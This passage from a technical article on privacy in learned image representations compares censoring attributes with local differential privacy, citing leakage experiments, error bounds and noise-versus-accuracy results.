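The theorem shows that something must leak, but that needn't be race, so it may still be possible to hide race from the hair-colour company. Suppose the people in the example's pictures also differ in race, and race is unrelated to hair colour and to labelling errors. A representation that contains only the visible hair colour then reveals nothing about race, although it still helps an attacker guess the artificial code. Similarly, *Statistic Maximal Leakage* (2024) reports that released data kept some usefulness even with a guarantee of zero leakage about the chosen secret.

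He and colleagues accept the theorem and limit their aim to one specified attribute. Nobody appears to have published a challenge to the proof.

In practice, attributes are harder to separate than in the example. Stadler and colleagues trained encoders on LFWA+ with each of 12 attributes as the task and tried to infer the others. For every task, at least one attribute had a leakage ratio above U. For example, an encoder trained to detect smiling helped to infer whether a person was labelled "white", and one trained to detect oval faces revealed a lot about gender. They then censored the most exposed attribute for each task. Its leakage fell, but another attribute always exceeded U, which they call a "whack-a-mole" effect. They also found at least one attribute above U for every task in tests with a larger network, earlier layers, model updates and hospital records.

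These experiments matter more for privacy than the theorem does, because they involve attributes people care about. But the threshold is easy to exceed when the encoder is poor at its task, since U is then close to 1.

For a single named attribute, the cost depends on how strongly s and y are associated. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, derived a bound for yes-or-no labels. Let A be the attacker's advantage, which is how much more often the best attack answers "yes" for people with the attribute than for people without it. Let d be the Jensen–Shannon distance, from 0 to 1, between the two groups' distributions of y. If A is at most d², the task classifier's error rates in the two groups satisfy

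error₀ + error₁ ≥ ½ (d − √A)².

In the chest X-ray data, d is about 0.70. If the embeddings hide chest tubes completely, A is 0 and the two error rates add up to at least 0.24.

A simpler argument gives a much higher minimum here. If A is 0, the classifier must predict pneumothorax equally often with and without a tube, but the true rates are 88% and 11%. Its errors have to make up the difference of 77 percentage points, so in general

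error₀ + error₁ ≥ |β| − A.

The average of the two error rates is therefore at least 38%, compared with about 50% for always answering "no pneumothorax". This loss of accuracy comes from the strict aim of hiding s completely. Releasing the diagnosis alone would meet the conditional aim without that loss.

Other researchers calculate the best possible release directly. The 2025 paper *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* reviews this work and notes that the most useful release that leaks nothing about a secret can be found by solving a linear problem. Later studies allow a small leak. These calculations need the joint distribution of the data and the secret, which nobody knows for photographs.

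Zhao and colleagues also derived a minimum error rate for the attacker. If h = H(s | e) is the remaining uncertainty, in bits, about a yes-or-no attribute, every attacker has an error rate of at least h / (2 log₂(6/h)). The bound is loose. When e reveals nothing about a balanced attribute, h is 1 and the attacker is wrong half the time, but the formula gives a minimum of only 19%. In their experiments, they had to estimate h from a trained attacker's loss, which is usually higher than h, so the calculated minimum isn't guaranteed to hold.

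### Noise that limits every inference

Local differential privacy limits inferences about every attribute, including those nobody has thought of. It applies differential privacy to each person's data before release, so it covers a customer whose photograph was never in a training set. The phone adds random noise to e so that for any two images x and x′, and any set O of possible outputs,

P(output in O | x) ≤ exp(ε) × P(output in O | x′).

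The data holder chooses ε, and a smaller value requires more noise. Some versions add a small allowance, δ, to the right-hand side.

To see what this means for a yes-or-no attribute, average the inequality over all images with the attribute and all images without it. Any output is then at most exp(ε) times as likely for one group as for the other. By Bayes' rule, seeing the output can multiply the attacker's odds by at most exp(ε). If half of the customers have the attribute, the odds start at 1, and the success rate can't exceed

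exp(ε) / (exp(ε) + 1).

With ε = 1, the limit is 73.1%. It holds for any attack classifier and any amount of auxiliary data. It also holds for an attacker who knows y, but the starting odds then depend on y. For example, 39% of the images with pneumothorax show a chest tube. With ε = 1, an attacker who knows the diagnosis could be at most 64% sure that one of these images shows a tube.

The guarantee covers one release. If the phone sends two copies of the same representation with independent noise, each at ε = 1, the total is ε = 2.

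### What the noise costs

The noise affects permitted facts as well as hidden ones, so the same limit applies to the task. With ε = 1, no recipient can correctly predict a balanced yes-or-no task label more than 73.1% of the time.

Practical methods lose even more. Ha, Schlegel and colleagues (*Jacobian-Guided Anisotropic Noise Reshaping for Enhancing Representation Utility under Local Differential Privacy*, 2026) classified photographs into ten kinds of object from representations with 64 numbers. They used a public classifier to find the directions in which changing the representation most affects the answer. Their method adds less noise in those directions and more in the others, without weakening the guarantee. The table compares the attacker's limit with task accuracy under standard Laplace noise and under the best method at each ε. Accuracy was 83.7% without noise, and guessing would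 give 10%.

| ε | Attacker's limit, balanced attribute | Task accuracy, Laplace noise | Task accuracy, best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 10.0% | 12.0% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 10.4% | 19.4% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 11.1% | 37.5% |
| 7.5 | 99.94% | 11.8% | 49.8% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 12.5% | 58.4% |

At ε = 7.5, the noise lowers task accuracy by 34 points, yet the guarantee would still allow an attacker to be almost certain. A real attacker would probably do much worse than that limit, because the noise hides other attributes too. But the data holder would again be relying on attack tests rather than the guarantee.

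Most of this loss of accuracy comes from protecting 64 numbers when the recipient needs one label. If the phone can compute the label, it can use randomised response, which *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes. The phone sends the predicted label with some probability and otherwise sends a random other label. With ten labels, it can send the predicted one with probability exp(ε) / (exp(ε) + 9). At ε = 5, accuracy in Ha and colleagues' task would be about 79%, compared with 37.5% for their best result. Their classifier is public, so a phone that runs the encoder could probably run the classifier too.

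The phone can also add noise to the image itself. *LDP-Slicing* (2026) does this to stop a server from rebuilding a picture or matching it to a public photograph of the same person. The privacy guarantee also covers every representation later computed from the noisy image.

Zhao and colleagues compared local differential privacy with censoring on UTKFace, where the task was to predict gender while hiding age or ethnicity. The differentially private methods either lost much more accuracy on gender than censoring did or left age or ethnicity easy to infer. Censoring did better because it targeted one attribute, but it gives no comparable guarantee against other attackers or for other attributes.

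A large ε can protect better than the simple limit suggests. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) calculates limits on an attacker's success from the full trade-off between false positives and false negatives, which ε alone describes only roughly. For state-level data from the 2020 US census, released with ε = 10.6, this method lowered the limit on an attacker's gain over guessing from more than 99 percentage points, under a standard analysis, to 52. The paper also cites experiments in which even an ε above 10 prevented practical reconstruction attacks.

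Stadler and colleagues prove that local differential privacy also limits the leakage ratio, to at most exp(ε) for every attribute. They conclude that least privilege can't preserve more usefulness than differential privacy, because the same ceiling on usefulness applies to both. The two-picture example suggests that this conclusion is too strong. To keep the leakage ratio at 1.5, the phone can report the wrong colour 25% of the time, and the recipient predicts the label correctly in 70% of cases. Differential privacy with exp(ε) = 1.5 requires the phone to report the wrong colour 40% of the time, which lowers task accuracy to 58%. Least privilege allows higher accuracy here because it limits the attacker's average success over the population, whereas differential privacy limits what the output can reveal about each person.

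Jin and colleagues propose a narrower guarantee for services that release only a prediction. If the prediction is the same for every input within a distance R of the customer's input, it can't help an attacker tell those inputs apart. They certify this by running the model on many noisy copies of the input, and allow a probability α that the certificate is wrong. In one test, an attacker used a prediction and a person's other attributes to narrow down a secret numerical attribute. Their method widened the median range of values consistent with the prediction from 23.50 to 29.96. This reduces what y itself reveals, which conditional least privilege does not do, but it doesn't protect a representation the phone has already sent.
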